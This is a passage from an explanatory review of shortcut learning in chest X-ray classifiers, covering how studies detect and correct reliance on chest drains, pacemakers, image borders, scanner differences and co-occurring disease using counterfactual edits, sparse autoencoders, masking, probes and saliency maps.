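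Adding a drain to the image raised the predicted probability of pneumothorax by 22 points when drains had perfectly accompanied the disease in training, by 10 points at 75%, and by 2 points when drains were uninformative. This is good evidence that a pneumothorax classifier can learn to use the drain, or at least something the generator adds with it.

Removing a drain had much less effect. Even for the network trained on the 100% set, it lowered the probability by only 4 points, whereas removing a pacemaker lowered the probability of an enlarged heart by 40 points. One possible reason is redundancy, as in the earlier example of the marker and the border. Anything that usually accompanied a drain in training also predicted the disease, so the network could still use it after the drain was removed.

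However, the edit may also have failed to remove the drains fully. In a separate check on 164 images with drains, the edits changed the classifier's confidence that a drain was present by only 0.22 on average, compared with 0.76 for pacemakers and 0.37 for rulers. Many drains were probably still partly visible, since a drain is long and thin and may cross half the chest, while a pacemaker is compact. This seems the most likely explanation for much of the small effect.

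The probability scale could also hide an effect, because a probability near 100% barely changes even when the log-odds score drops by 2 units. The published averages don't distinguish between these explanations, so they don't show how much of the prediction would remain after a clean removal.

### What the edit may change by accident

Weng and colleagues trained the drain classifier only on patients with a pneumothorax, to keep the generator from altering signs of the disease along with the drain. A pneumothorax's presence therefore could not help the classifier recognise a drain, though its size still might.

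The mask limits unintended changes but doesn't guarantee that only the drain is edited, because it covers whatever the generator changed most. Drains also end in the space where the air collects, so filling in the area behind a tube could easily alter the edge of the lung.

The network trained on the 50% set provides a partial check on whether the edits changed anything besides the drains. Drains did not help it predict pneumothorax, so it had to rely more on the disease, and its predictions should have shifted if the edits had changed visible signs of pneumothorax. They moved by only 3 points on average in either direction, so the edits probably left those signs mostly intact. But this check would miss changes to other objects. If the generator tended to add a heart-monitor lead with each drain, both might affect the predictions of a network trained on the 100% set but not those of the network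 trained on the 50% set. The 22-point rise could then include the effect of the lead.

### AI agents that look for spurious features

FastDiME can only test a cue that someone has already thought of. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used AI agents to search for cues inside a network and found several candidates besides the chest drain.

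The training set for the pneumothorax classifier contained 1,152 CheXpert images, half showing both a pneumothorax and a drain and half showing neither. The classifier was a single layer on top of RAD-DINO, an existing network for chest X-rays whose weights stayed fixed during training. RAD-DINO divides an image into patches and represents each patch as 768 numbers. These numbers are hard to interpret individually because a drain might slightly change hundreds of them.

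A sparse autoencoder is a second network that helps with this. It learns to rebuild each list of numbers by adding together a few patterns from a large collection, much as a cook might describe many dishes with a limited set of ingredients. In this experiment the collection held 12,288 patterns, called features, and the autoencoder could use only 64 of them for any one patch. It might describe a patch where a tube crosses a rib as:

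5 × tube feature + 3 × rib feature + smaller amounts of others

The autoencoder's features have no meanings assigned in advance. Because it can use only a few at a time, many of them come to correspond to something recognisable, but someone still has to look at the images and name each one.

Fel and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, for this. They selected the 120 features that best separated the training images with pneumothorax from those without. For each feature, they gave the model the five X-rays where the feature was strongest, with the relevant patches highlighted, and the model described and scored what they showed.

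The researchers gave the model two sets of instructions. In one, they told it that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain, and asked how specifically each feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. This "tube agent" gave 24 features a score of at least 8 out of 10. In the other, they didn't mention drains and asked only whether a feature marked something that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax. This general agent selected 38 features, 18 of which the tube agent had also selected. Its selections included features for tubes, but also for heart-monitor (ECG) leads near the shoulders, text such as "portable" at the top of the image, and a strip of black padding along the bottom edge.

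The general agent didn't come up with the categories of devices, text and image borders unaided, because its instructions listed them as examples of what to look for. But the features had already passed the first selection, so they differed between images with and without pneumothorax. Something other than the drain could therefore have helped a classifier trained on these images.

### One drain, or several cues?

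Fel and colleagues then tested whether they could stop the classifier from using the selected features. They found the direction in which RAD-DINO's 768 numbers tended to move when a drain was present. If v is that direction and w is the classifier's list of weights, a drain changes the score in proportion to w · v, the sum of the products of their matching entries. One version of the method adds the square of w · v to the quantity that training minimises. Training then favours weights that fit the diagnoses but respond as little as possible to the drain, although the underlying features still contain information about it.

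The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever of the four groups the classifier handled worst. Ordinary training gave 33.3%. Training the same classifier on balanced data, in which drains did not predict the disease, gave 56.0%.

Penalising the single direction derived from drain labels closed most of this gap. The researchers also grouped images by whether each agent's selected features were strong or weak, and derived up to eight directions from the differences between the groups. Penalising these larger sets matched or exceeded the 56.0% in several cases.

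They offer two explanations for why one direction wasn't enough. Drains vary in side, course and position, so a network may need several directions to represent them. Alternatively, the agents may have found several different cues that correlated with the diagnosis, including other lines and the image borders.

The results fit both explanations. The tube agent's directions worked about as well as the general agent's, which suggests that text and borders added little. When derived from drain labels alone, eight directions also worked better than one. This could be because the drain's appearance varies, but patients with drains may also have more leads and other lines, which would show up in the same comparison. The paper does not report a more direct test, which would penalise only the 20 features that the general agent selected and the tube agent did not.

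The accuracies are imprecise because each group has only 25 patients. An accuracy of 56.0% corresponds to 14 correct answers, and one more or fewer would change it by 4 percentage points. It is also only 6 points above the 50% expected from a coin flip. Although the agents never saw a drain label, the researchers used drain labels to balance the images that the agents' features sorted, and to choose their settings by checking accuracy in the four groups.

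### Correcting for the drain alone

Two other studies from 2026 corrected for drains specifically. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) adjusted the trained classifier's scores without changing the classifier itself. In their CheXpert training data, 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other patients did not. A classifier trained on such data learns to start from a high estimate of the chance of pneumothorax for patients with a drain and a low one for patients without.

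The correction adjusts the predictions as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. For example, suppose 75% of patients with drains and 25% of those without have a pneumothorax. To adjust both groups to 50%, the method divides the predicted odds by 3 for patients with drains and multiplies them by 3 for the others. A prediction of 75% for a patient with a drain becomes 50%, and so does a prediction of 25% for a patient without one. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a more flexible correction for each group on validation images.

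They measured two AUCs. The first compared patients who had both a pneumothorax and a drain with patients who had neither, so the presence of a drain suggested the correct label. The second compared patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain with patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax, so the presence of a drain suggested the wrong label. The DenseNet below was trained in full, while the other two models are large pretrained medical models with a new final classifier.

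| Classifier | Drain helps, before | Drain helps, after | Drain misleads, before | Drain misleads, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 | 0.757 | 0.568 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 | 0.730 | 0.642 | 0.893 |

Before the correction, the DenseNet usually ranked a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax above an untreated patient who had one. Afterwards, it did equally well in both comparisons, so the scores must have contained other useful information that the drain's effect had hidden. Kina and Petersen conclude that the classifier's features still held signs of the disease. This is plausible, but some of that information could come from other shortcuts.

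The correction treats all patients with drains alike, so it removes the average effect of everything that separates them from other patients, including leads, bedside imaging and the tube itself. Its success therefore doesn't show that the tube was the whole cue. The correction also hardly changes how the classifier ranks patients within the group with drains or the group without. If the classifier uses a heart-monitor lead to rank one patient without a drain above another, it will continue to do so. Using the correction in a hospital would also require a person or another program to check each new X-ray for a drain.

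Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, retrained the classifier instead. A clinician asked an AI coding agent for a pneumothorax model that didn't depend on drains. The agent built a drain detector, used it to label the NIH images and balanced the training data across the four combinations of drain and disease. It also added a second output to predict drains from the network's features, and trained the network so that its features would make this prediction fail.

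In the NIH test set, the partial correlation between pneumothorax predictions and drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms in images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no influence. The share of missed pneumothoraces in images without drains fell from 84% to 32%. This is also close to the expected share, since Pedersen and colleagues count 973 images without drains among the 2,665 pneumothorax images in the standard NIH test set, or 37%.

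The new model also did better on images without drains from other hospitals. AUC rose from 0.817 to 0.861 on one public collection, from 0.873 to 0.963 on another and from 0.701 to 0.898 on images from Nagoya. Neither model could have used a drain as a cue on these images, so the new one must have learned something more useful. But the agent had also added two general techniques against overfitting, so the gains can't be credited to the drain correction alone. Zhao and colleagues did not report whether the model still relied on leads, text or borders.

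Correcting for the drain therefore seems to remove most of the errors linked to drains, but neither study shows that it removes the rest of the shortcut. The corrected models in both studies also did worse on treated patients than on untreated ones. The two pretrained models in the table had higher AUCs when the drain was misleading than when it was helpful, and the coding agent's model found 68% of pneumothoraces without drains but only 55% of those with them. The models may have been overcorrected, or treated cases may be harder to see because the drain has already let out much of the air. If treated cases are harder to see, the original gap in favour of patients with drains would understate how much the classifiers relied on the tube or other features that appear with it.

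### Who labelled the drains

All of this depends on knowing which X-rays show a drain, and most collections don't record that. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist label drains, but only in their test images. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, two data science students labelled the CheXpert images and discussed the ones they disagreed on.

Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, extended this approach to 3,709 NIH images. Two of the researchers, neither with a medical background, studied guides to chest tubes and independently labelled each image. They kept the 3,543 images both were certain about. A detector trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.921 on their own test labels, and 0.926 and 0.896 on two sets labelled by a radiologist. Careful non-experts seem able to recognise drains.

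However, all of those NIH images came from patients labelled as having a pneumothorax. To separate the effect of the drain from that of the disease, researchers also need images of patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, and in the NIH collection the drain labels for such patients mostly come from machines. Weng and colleagues trained a detector on the 3,543 images, ran it on the rest of the collection, and kept the images it scored above 0.8 or below 0.01. Kina and Petersen did something similar on CheXpert, keeping only the images with the highest and lowest tenths of scores. Their detector had an AUC of 0.84, measured on just 60 test images. Fel and colleagues also used labels from a detector. *Beyond Distribution Shift* used one trained on Boston X-rays whose reports mentioned drains.

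These detectors make mistakes. Pedersen and colleagues show five images that stood out when they inspected their NIH and PadChest data by hand. Three of the five, all NIH images automatically labelled "no drain", had a small drain in a top corner. The images are few and hand-picked, so they can't give an error rate. But errors of this kind would put patients with drains into the comparison group and make the effect of a drain look smaller than it is.

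Keeping only the detector's most confident answers should reduce such errors, but it also favours large, obvious drains, so the results may not apply to faint ones. A different error would be harder to notice. If the detector had learned to recognise drains partly from the leads and other lines around them, its "drain" label would also track those objects. Balancing or correcting for that label could then change the effect of all of them at once, and the researchers would attribute the result to the drain.

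## Heart and lung findings in PadChest: pacemakers, image edges and scanners

A chest drain is easy to name and to look for in other images. People are less likely to notice or search for cues that have no outline, such as the noise or texture a scanner gives to a whole image. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget and colleagues looked for cues of any sort in PadChest, the Spanish collection, by hiding either the lungs or everything else. They could name one cue, a pacemaker, which raised the score for an enlarged heart. They also found that their networks used the edges of some images, but they could not explain why.

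They kept 93,203 X-rays for which good lung outlines were available and studied five findings: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, pneumothorax, effusion (fluid around the lungs) and atelectasis (a part of the lung that has lost its air).

### Five versions of each X-ray

The researchers prepared five versions of every X-ray:

- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a rectangle around both lungs blacked out
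- the lungs alone, cut out along their outline
- the rectangle alone

The rectangle hides the shape of the lungs and most of what lies between them, including much of the heart.

They trained five DenseNet-121 networks on each version, holding back a different fifth of the training data each time, and tested each network on all five versions. When the training and test versions matched, the AUCs for effusion were between 0.85 and 0.93. The AUC for pneumonia was at least 0.74 even with the whole rectangle blacked out.

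Part of this could come from recognising the type of patient. As a baseline, the researchers trained a logistic regression on birth year, sex and projection, without images. Its AUCs were 0.77 for an enlarged heart, 0.72 for effusion, 0.71 for atelectasis, 0.70 for pneumothorax and 0.60 for pneumonia. The networks given images without lungs did better on every finding, so they probably used something besides those three facts. But the baseline is fairly weak, because it assumes that the log odds of disease change by the same amount with each year of age and has no information about whether a patient is frail, overweight or attached to a monitor.

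For all five findings, the networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on lungs alone. When tested on lungs cut out along their outline, the networks had AUCs close to or below 0.5 for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia.

These networks may have done worse on the lungs alone partly because a pair of lungs on a black background is a very unusual picture, so the drop doesn't establish that they ignored the lungs. Sourget and colleagues compared the networks' features for full and masked images using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The average was 0.90 with the lungs blacked out and 0.76 with the lungs alone, so showing only the lungs changed the features more than hiding them did. Networks trained on images of the lungs alone did well on such images, so the lungs did contain usable information.

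The researchers also tested every network on 22,004 full images from the NIH collection:

| Trained on | Enlarged heart | Effusion | Pneumonia | Atelectasis | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Rectangle alone | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Lungs alone | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Lungs blacked out | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
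| Rectangle blacked out | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

On the NIH images, the networks trained without lungs did little better than chance, as expected if they had learned cues peculiar to PadChest. However, the NIH images were all unmasked, and only the networks in the first row had trained on unmasked images. The first row is therefore the fairest test, and its AUC for effusion was 0.72, compared with at least 0.85 on PadChest.

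### What a doctor could still find outside the lungs

Some real signs of disease lie outside the lungs. An enlarged heart stays visible when only the lungs are blacked out. Effusion collects in the pleural space, between the lung and the chest wall, which a lung outline may not fully cover. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, extended their chest outline below the lungs for this reason. A rectangle drawn tightly around the lungs could also miss fluid at the bottom.

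To address this, Sourget and colleagues enlarged (dilated) the mask in steps. If a network trained on full images were using the heart or the pleural edge, its AUC should fall sharply as soon as the mask covered them. For most findings, the largest fall came only at a dilation factor of 100 or more, when most of the image was black. In the example they show, a factor of 300 covers the entire image. The AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the image was completely masked.

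This is better evidence of a shortcut than the first masks gave, because a doctor can't diagnose pneumonia from a strip of shoulder and background. The evidence is still imperfect because an enlarged mask shows the lungs' approximate size and position in the image.

The researchers also ran the test in reverse, starting with only the lungs and gradually restoring the surroundings. The AUC came close to its full-image level at a dilation factor of about 50. A margin that wide could include the heart and the pleural edge as well as tubes and wires, so this half of the test doesn't separate medical signs from shortcuts.

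A radiology resident with five years' experience labeled 75 of the same images, three for each combination of finding and version, to test what a person could diagnose from them. Thirty of the images showed no lungs, and these contained 35 cases of the five conditions in total. The resident identified two of the 35, both in images with the lungs blacked out along their outline, and one of the two was an enlarged heart that was still clearly visible.

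The resident's result of 2 out of 35 supports the idea that the networks were using something doctors don't. It would be stronger evidence if the paper gave a matching count for the full images, which it says were also difficult. The resident had no information about projection or the patient's history, and radiologists aren't trained to read X-rays with the lungs missing.

### Pacemakers and image edges

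Masking showed that useful information remained outside the lungs but did not identify it. To do that, Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, which divides an image into patches, blacks out many different combinations of them, and calculates each patch's average effect on the score.

Averaging over combinations helps with redundant cues. In the earlier example, either a marker or a border was enough for a score of 6, so removing one at a time revealed neither. SHAP averages over both orders of adding them. The marker adds 6 if it comes first and 0 if second, so it gets a credit of 3, and so does the border.

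In one X-ray, SHAP attributed a higher score for an enlarged heart to a pacemaker. In an X-ray without a pacemaker, it attributed the higher score to the heart itself, so the network could also use the relevant organ. The pacemaker cue is easy to understand because heart disease can lead to both a pacemaker and an enlarged heart. It is also easy to check for in other images.

It is unknown how much pacemakers mattered across PadChest, because the researchers showed only a few maps and did not remove pacemakers from any images. Weng and colleagues used generated edits to remove them from CheXpert images, and found that the effect depended heavily on how strongly pacemakers were correlated with the disease in the training data.

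The edges are harder to explain. In images without lungs, SHAP highlighted areas at the border of the picture, far from the heart, where the researchers could see nothing to justify it. One possible cue is the black padding they had added to images that weren't square. Its width revealed the original proportions, which may differ between machines or projections. Another is a common artifact in the top left corner, which Pooch et al. (2019) found by averaging 10,000 PadChest X-rays in *Can we trust deep learning models diagnosis?* The artifact would help a network only if it were more frequent, or looked different, in patients with the disease, and nobody has shown this.

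The SHAP maps may also exaggerate how much the edges matter in ordinary use. With the lungs blacked out, the edges were much of what remained, so SHAP could attribute the predictions to little else. In the reverse dilation test, the networks came close to their usual AUC while much of the outer part of the image was probably still hidden. The edges therefore seem to be a backup cue that a network can use when the chest is missing but doesn't need otherwise. Painting over the borders of otherwise complete X-rays would test this directly.

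SHAP is even less suited to a cue spread over the whole picture. If a scanner adds the same noise everywhere, each patch gets a small share of the attribution, and the map may look like a map of the chest. Sourget and colleagues themselves warn that a map of one image may not reveal noise from a scanner or its settings.

Cues of this sort also seem harder to remove. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added either faint noise or a small square to CheXpert images, so that it perfectly predicted pneumothorax in training. They trained networks on these images to imitate a second network that had learned from a small, clean set. They then compared the share of pneumothoraces each network found with the cue and without it. With ordinary training, the two shares differed by 99 to 100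 percentage points for either cue. Their method cut this gap to 8 points for a square in a fixed place and 4 for one that moved around, but only to 38 for noise. Some of the remaining gap for noise may come from the noise degrading the image, because a network trained on clean images had a gap of 13 points.

### The right region for the wrong reason

Masking can also make a model look sounder than it is. Sourget and colleagues repeated the test with the same five image versions on Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 eye photographs labelled for glaucoma, masking the optic disc instead of the lungs. The AUCs were as expected if the model relied on the disc. They were 0.78 with only the disc visible, 0.68 for the full photograph, 0.58 with the disc blacked out along its outline and 0.44 with a rectangle around it blacked out.

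But a network can use the disc without measuring its proportions. The researchers tested for this in the experiment described earlier, when they enlarged the visible area for only one group of patients and the AUC jumped to 1.0. They take the jump as a sign that the network may rely on disc size. Size also misleads doctors, who tend to judge large discs glaucomatous and small ones healthy. Because disc size varies between populations, a network that used it could do worse for groups with few patients in the training data.

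The jump may be too large for that explanation, though. It came at a dilation factor of 5, on images 512 pixels wide. An AUC of 1.0 means the two groups no longer overlapped at all, but discs naturally differ in size by more than a few pixels. Enlarging the mask adds a thin ring of retina around the disc without making the disc itself bigger. The network had not been trained on images with this ring and may have been reacting to it. Either way, it was responding to something other than the disc's proportions.

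The test also applies only to networks trained on masked photographs, where the edge of the mask traces the disc exactly. A network trained on full photographs might behave differently. SHAP, applied to a glaucoma photograph, highlighted both the disc and the boundary of the eye, where the three cameras used for Chákṣu leave different traces. One prints text there and another crops the edge.

### Scanner noise or the letter "R"

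PadChest's X-rays came from Philips and Imaging Dynamics scanners. In an August 2026 study of MedCLIP, a model trained on both X-rays and radiology reports, Pedersen and colleagues examined whether a classifier uses the difference between the two makes. They left the model's image network, a ResNet-50, unchanged and attached 17 linear probes, 16 at successive depths and one at the end. Each probe is a single layer that predicts the diagnosis from the features available at that point.

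The idea came from Boland and colleagues, who had attached probes to networks trained on their planted cues. They defined confidence as the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5. Confidence was already unusually high in the earliest layers when the cue was noise, but did not rise much until later layers when the cue was a square. This is probably because early layers respond to simple local patterns such as noise, while recognising an object takes more processing.

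If real shortcuts behave the same way, a drain should raise confidence in later layers and a scanner should raise it in earlier ones. For pneumothorax in NIH images, confidence stayed low until the 13th block of layers, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with the disease. In PadChest, it jumped at the third block and reached 0.42 for healthy patients X-rayed on the Imaging Dynamics machine. Pedersen and colleagues consider this early jump consistent with scanner noise.

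They also explain why it doesn't settle the matter. The Imaging Dynamics images have an "R" marker in the corner, a small object like Boland's square. Because the marker and scanner appear together, a probe that separates the two sets of images could be using either. That machine also supplied very few of the pneumothorax cases, only 29 of the 248 in the training set and 4 of the 82 in the test set.

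The rarity of the disease could also produce some of the jump in the curves. Half of Boland's training images showed the disease, so a probe that had learned nothing would output 50%, a confidence of 0. Only 0.4% of the PadChest images showed a pneumothorax, so a probe that had learned just this base rate would output 0.4% for every image, a confidence of 0.496, without using any cue. The NIH curves suggest that rarity isn't the whole explanation, because they were low early on even though only 3% of the training images were positive.

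Linear probes can also miss information that a model's features contain. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tried to predict patients' sex from MedCLIP's final features. A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.59, and a small nonlinear network reached 0.94.

The AUCs give stronger evidence than the confidence curves. A second study, *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen and colleagues, 2026), trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to detect pneumothorax in PadChest and also reported results for each scanner. The last two rows below are calculated from the published counts and AUCs, as for Zech and colleagues' two hospitals.

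| | MedCLIP with probe | ResNet-50 from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax cases in test set, Philips | 78 | 74 |
| Pneumothorax cases in test set, Imaging Dynamics | 4 | 3 |
| AUC among Philips images | 0.801 | 0.636 |
| AUC among Imaging Dynamics images | 0.852 | 0.525 |
| AUC for all images | 0.875 | 0.796 |
| AUC from the scanner alone (calculated) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AUC if every Philips image ranked above every Imaging Dynamics image (calculated) | 0.88 | 0.80 |

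Both models did better on the mixed images than their results for Philips patients would suggest, and both combined AUCs are almost exactly what a model would get by always ranking Philips images higher. The difference is large for the network trained from scratch, whose AUC was 0.796 on the mixed images but at most 0.636 among patients X-rayed on the same machine. Ranking patients by scanner alone would have given an AUC above 0.636.

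MedCLIP's results for an enlarged heart are a useful comparison because the scanners and markers were the same, but the disease was about equally common on both scanners. The combined AUC was 0.905, between the AUCs for the two scanners (0.893 and 0.917), and the confidence curves showed no sign of a shortcut. The scanner seems to have affected the diagnosis only where it helped predict the disease.

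This still doesn't prove that the models used noise, or even the scanner. Pneumothorax was more than seven times as common among the Philips images, so the hospital probably used the two machines for different kinds of patients. The condition of the Philips patients' lungs could have raised their scores, as with Mount Sinai's sicker patients.

Sourget, Claßen and colleagues partly tested this by changing the training data. When the network trained on images from both machines, its average estimate during training was unusually low for the three Imaging Dynamics patients with a pneumothorax. When it trained on Philips images alone, those three no longer stood out, even though the training data included no images from their scanner. This would happen if the network had learned from the mixed data that Imaging Dynamics images are almost always negative. Their AUC rose from 0.525 to 0.666, but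 this means little with only three patients. Training on men from both scanners raised it to 0.693.

A radiology resident interviewed for the study said the scanner was the main source of variety in chest X-rays, because manufacturers process the raw image differently and this changes its texture. PadChest records only the scanner's manufacturer, but processing can also vary between machines from the same manufacturer.

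A generator can make an X-ray look as if it came from another scanner while keeping the patient the same. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) did this with PadChest, and results on the generated images correctly predicted whether each model would do better or worse on real images from the other scanner. But such an edit may also change the marker. In *Counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024), a generator that converted Imaging Dynamics images to the Philips style also removed the printed text, because Philips images never have any.

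According to the same paper, only some of the Imaging Dynamics images have text, so researchers could separate the effect of the text from that of the scanner by comparing images with and without text. They could also paste the "R" onto Philips images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their markers. If the pneumothorax score fell, the marker would be at least part of the cue.

### Whether a misplaced saliency map warns of an error

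Hospitals can't run experiments like these on every prediction. A common suggestion is to show doctors a saliency map so that they can distrust the model when the map highlights the wrong area. Chapagai and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer network design, on NIH images, then tested both at NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, on 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms, depending on the model and site.

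For each flagged finding, they measured how strongly the map was concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = share of the map inside the chest / share of the image that the chest occupies

If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the highlighting, enrichment is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. If the highlighting is spread evenly over the image, enrichment is 1.

The DenseNet's typical enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct findings and false alarms. The researchers then calculated how well enrichment ranked correct findings above false alarms. For the DenseNet, the AUC was 0.484 at NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi, and for the transformer it was never above 0.54. The model's own confidence did somewhat better, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.69.

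Combining enrichment with confidence, using a formula fitted at NIH, improved the AUC by no more than 0.005 at any site, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011. In Hanoi it lowered the AUC of the DenseNet's error detector by 0.023. At NIH, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more false alarms after accounting for confidence. In Hanoi they were associated with fewer, so the formula adjusted the scores there in the wrong direction. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the different mix of findings at each hospital.

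A map that highlights the chest is therefore no reason to trust a prediction. False alarms often come from something in the chest that resembles disease, and a cue in the texture of the lungs would also put the highlighting there. The study provides less evidence about maps that fall mostly outside the chest, because fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's flagged findings had an enrichment below 1. It also tested for errors rather than shortcuts, and a model that recognises an enlarged heart by the pacemaker will often be right.

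## Projection view and accompanying disease, tested with edited radiographs

An X-ray's projection and the presence of another disease are also suspected cues with no clear outline. Researchers can't cut them out of one image and paste them into another, so two recent studies used image generators to change them. Predictions shifted a lot in both studies. It is less certain that the generators changed only what the researchers intended, and the one that added diseases often made other changes too.

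### Adding one disease to a healthy chest

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, built their editor from two existing programs without further training. RoentGen is a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained on the Boston X-rays and their reports. It can draw a chest X-ray from a phrase such as "right pleural effusion", but the patient is imaginary. To edit a real patient's X-ray, the researchers put RoentGen's learned weights into Stable Diffusion's image-to-image program. Like FastDiME, the program adds noise to the X-ray and then removes it in steps. At each step it estimates the noise twice, with and without the text, and combines the estimates:

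noise used = estimate without text + w × (estimate with text − estimate without text)

The guidance weight, w, exaggerates any difference the text makes. With a weight of 4, a text that moves one estimate from 0.50 to 0.55 moves the value used to 0.70. A second setting, strength, determines how much noise the program adds, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). Cooke and colleagues used a weight of 4 and a strength of 0.4, after a radiologist had compared combinations on five images. (The paper lists the two values in the opposite order, but strength can't exceed 1.)

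The researchers edited 100 Boston X-rays with no recorded abnormality, adding each of eight diseases in turn. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 of the edited images without knowing what text had produced them, and they considered 93% realistic. An enlarged heart, pulmonary edema (fluid inside the lungs), effusion, pneumonia, hernia and a lung mass each appeared in 89% to 99% of the images meant to show them. Emphysema and lung nodules appeared in only 76% and 70%, so the researchers dropped them from the later tests.

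The editor also added unrequested diseases. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the edits for edema and in 35% to 50% of the edits for each of the other diseases. They saw edema in 46% of the edits for an enlarged heart. Edema often results from heart failure, so that pairing makes medical sense, but a hernia wouldn't explain an enlarged heart. Some of these hearts may have looked large before the edit. The readers didn't see the original X-rays or any other real ones, so the study can't show how often they would have called an unedited heart enlarged.

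### Higher predictions for everything else

Cooke and colleagues then gave the original and edited X-rays to four published models. Two were conventional networks that estimate many findings at once from shared features. The other two, ElixrB and Ark+, were foundation models, which developers train on large datasets for use in many tasks. The researchers converted each prediction to a percentile among that model's predictions for the whole collection, then calculated the median change in percentile after an edit.

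In all four models, adding one disease changed the predictions for the others. ElixrB responded strongly for every finding, most for pneumonia and edema, with rises of 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ responded least overall, but an added lung mass still raised its predictions for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points. The conventional network trained on several collections responded strongly to an added mass, effusion, enlarged heart or edema, while the one trained only on NIH images responded less.

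The researchers think the models partly track general sickness, so that "generally sicker individuals have higher predictions for all pathologic findings". This could easily happen in training, because very sick patients tend to have several findings at once. A feature that only indicates that a patient is sick, such as an X-ray taken lying down, therefore improves many predictions together.

The effect may be smaller in practice than the percentiles suggest. Only 0.3% of the NIH X-rays in the study showed a hernia, so a model could raise a patient without a hernia from the 20th percentile to the 90th and still rank every real hernia higher. Some of the rise is also reasonable, since an enlarged heart makes edema more likely.

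A bigger problem is that the editor sometimes enlarged the heart without being asked to. If it does this while adding an effusion, a higher prediction for an enlarged heart is correct, and a higher prediction for edema may come from the heart and not the effusion. The enlarged hearts probably don't explain all of the increases, though. Except in the edema edits, the readers saw an enlarged heart in at most half of the images. If predictions had risen only for those images, most of the median changes would have been close to zero.

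The editing process may also have left traces too subtle for the readers to notice, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge. A useful control would be to edit healthy X-rays with the text "no acute cardiopulmonary process", a standard phrase for a normal chest. Any rise in the predictions would come from the editing itself. The paper doesn't report this control for the four models. Both foundation models tended to predict edema whatever disease the editor had added, which a slight haze over the lungs might cause. But an artifact common to all edits wouldn't explain why Ark+'s predictions changed so much more when the editor added a mass than when it added other diseases. The models probably use accompanying disease to some extent, but these figures can't show how much.

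### Retraining on the edited images

Cooke and colleagues next trained a network on real X-rays from 20,000 NIH patients and 136,000 synthetic images. Because the editor might have added diseases other than the one requested, they used the readers' percentages as labels for those diseases. If 40% of effusion edits showed an enlarged heart, every effusion edit got a label of 0.4 for that finding.

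The table compares the new network with the published one trained on NIH images alone.

| Finding | NIH AUC, published | NIH AUC, new | PadChest AUC, published | PadChest AUC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hernia | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Lung mass | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Effusion | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
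| Enlarged heart | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

These gains could have come from having more examples of rare diseases rather than from removing a shortcut. The NIH X-rays eligible for the study included only 268 with edema and 191 with a hernia, and the synthetic set added roughly 16,000 images of each. Performance on those two findings improved most on the NIH images, which suggests that the added examples helped. The published network may also have had a different training procedure. Training the same network without the synthetic images would have been a fairer comparison.

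In the editing test, adding a disease changed the new network's predictions for other diseases much less. It still predicted pneumonia too often when a mass was added, and an enlarged heart too often when edema was added. It also tended to underpredict one disease when another was present, because each edit in its training data had requested only one disease. But the same editor produced both the training and test images, so a network could do well on this test by learning how each disease looks in RoentGen's images, without becoming more specific on real patients.

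### What a text instruction leaves open

The instruction "edema" specifies what the finished image should contain, but not what must stay the same. RoentGen learned from real X-rays and reports, and patients whose reports mention edema often have large hearts, so a typical image for that word shows both edema and a large heart. The guidance weight then amplifies the changes to both the lungs and the heart.

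*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) demonstrates this amplification on X-rays from Boston. When the researchers used ordinary guidance to change the finding, the patient's apparent race and sex also shifted. Guiding each factor separately reduced these shifts and changed the finding about as well or better.

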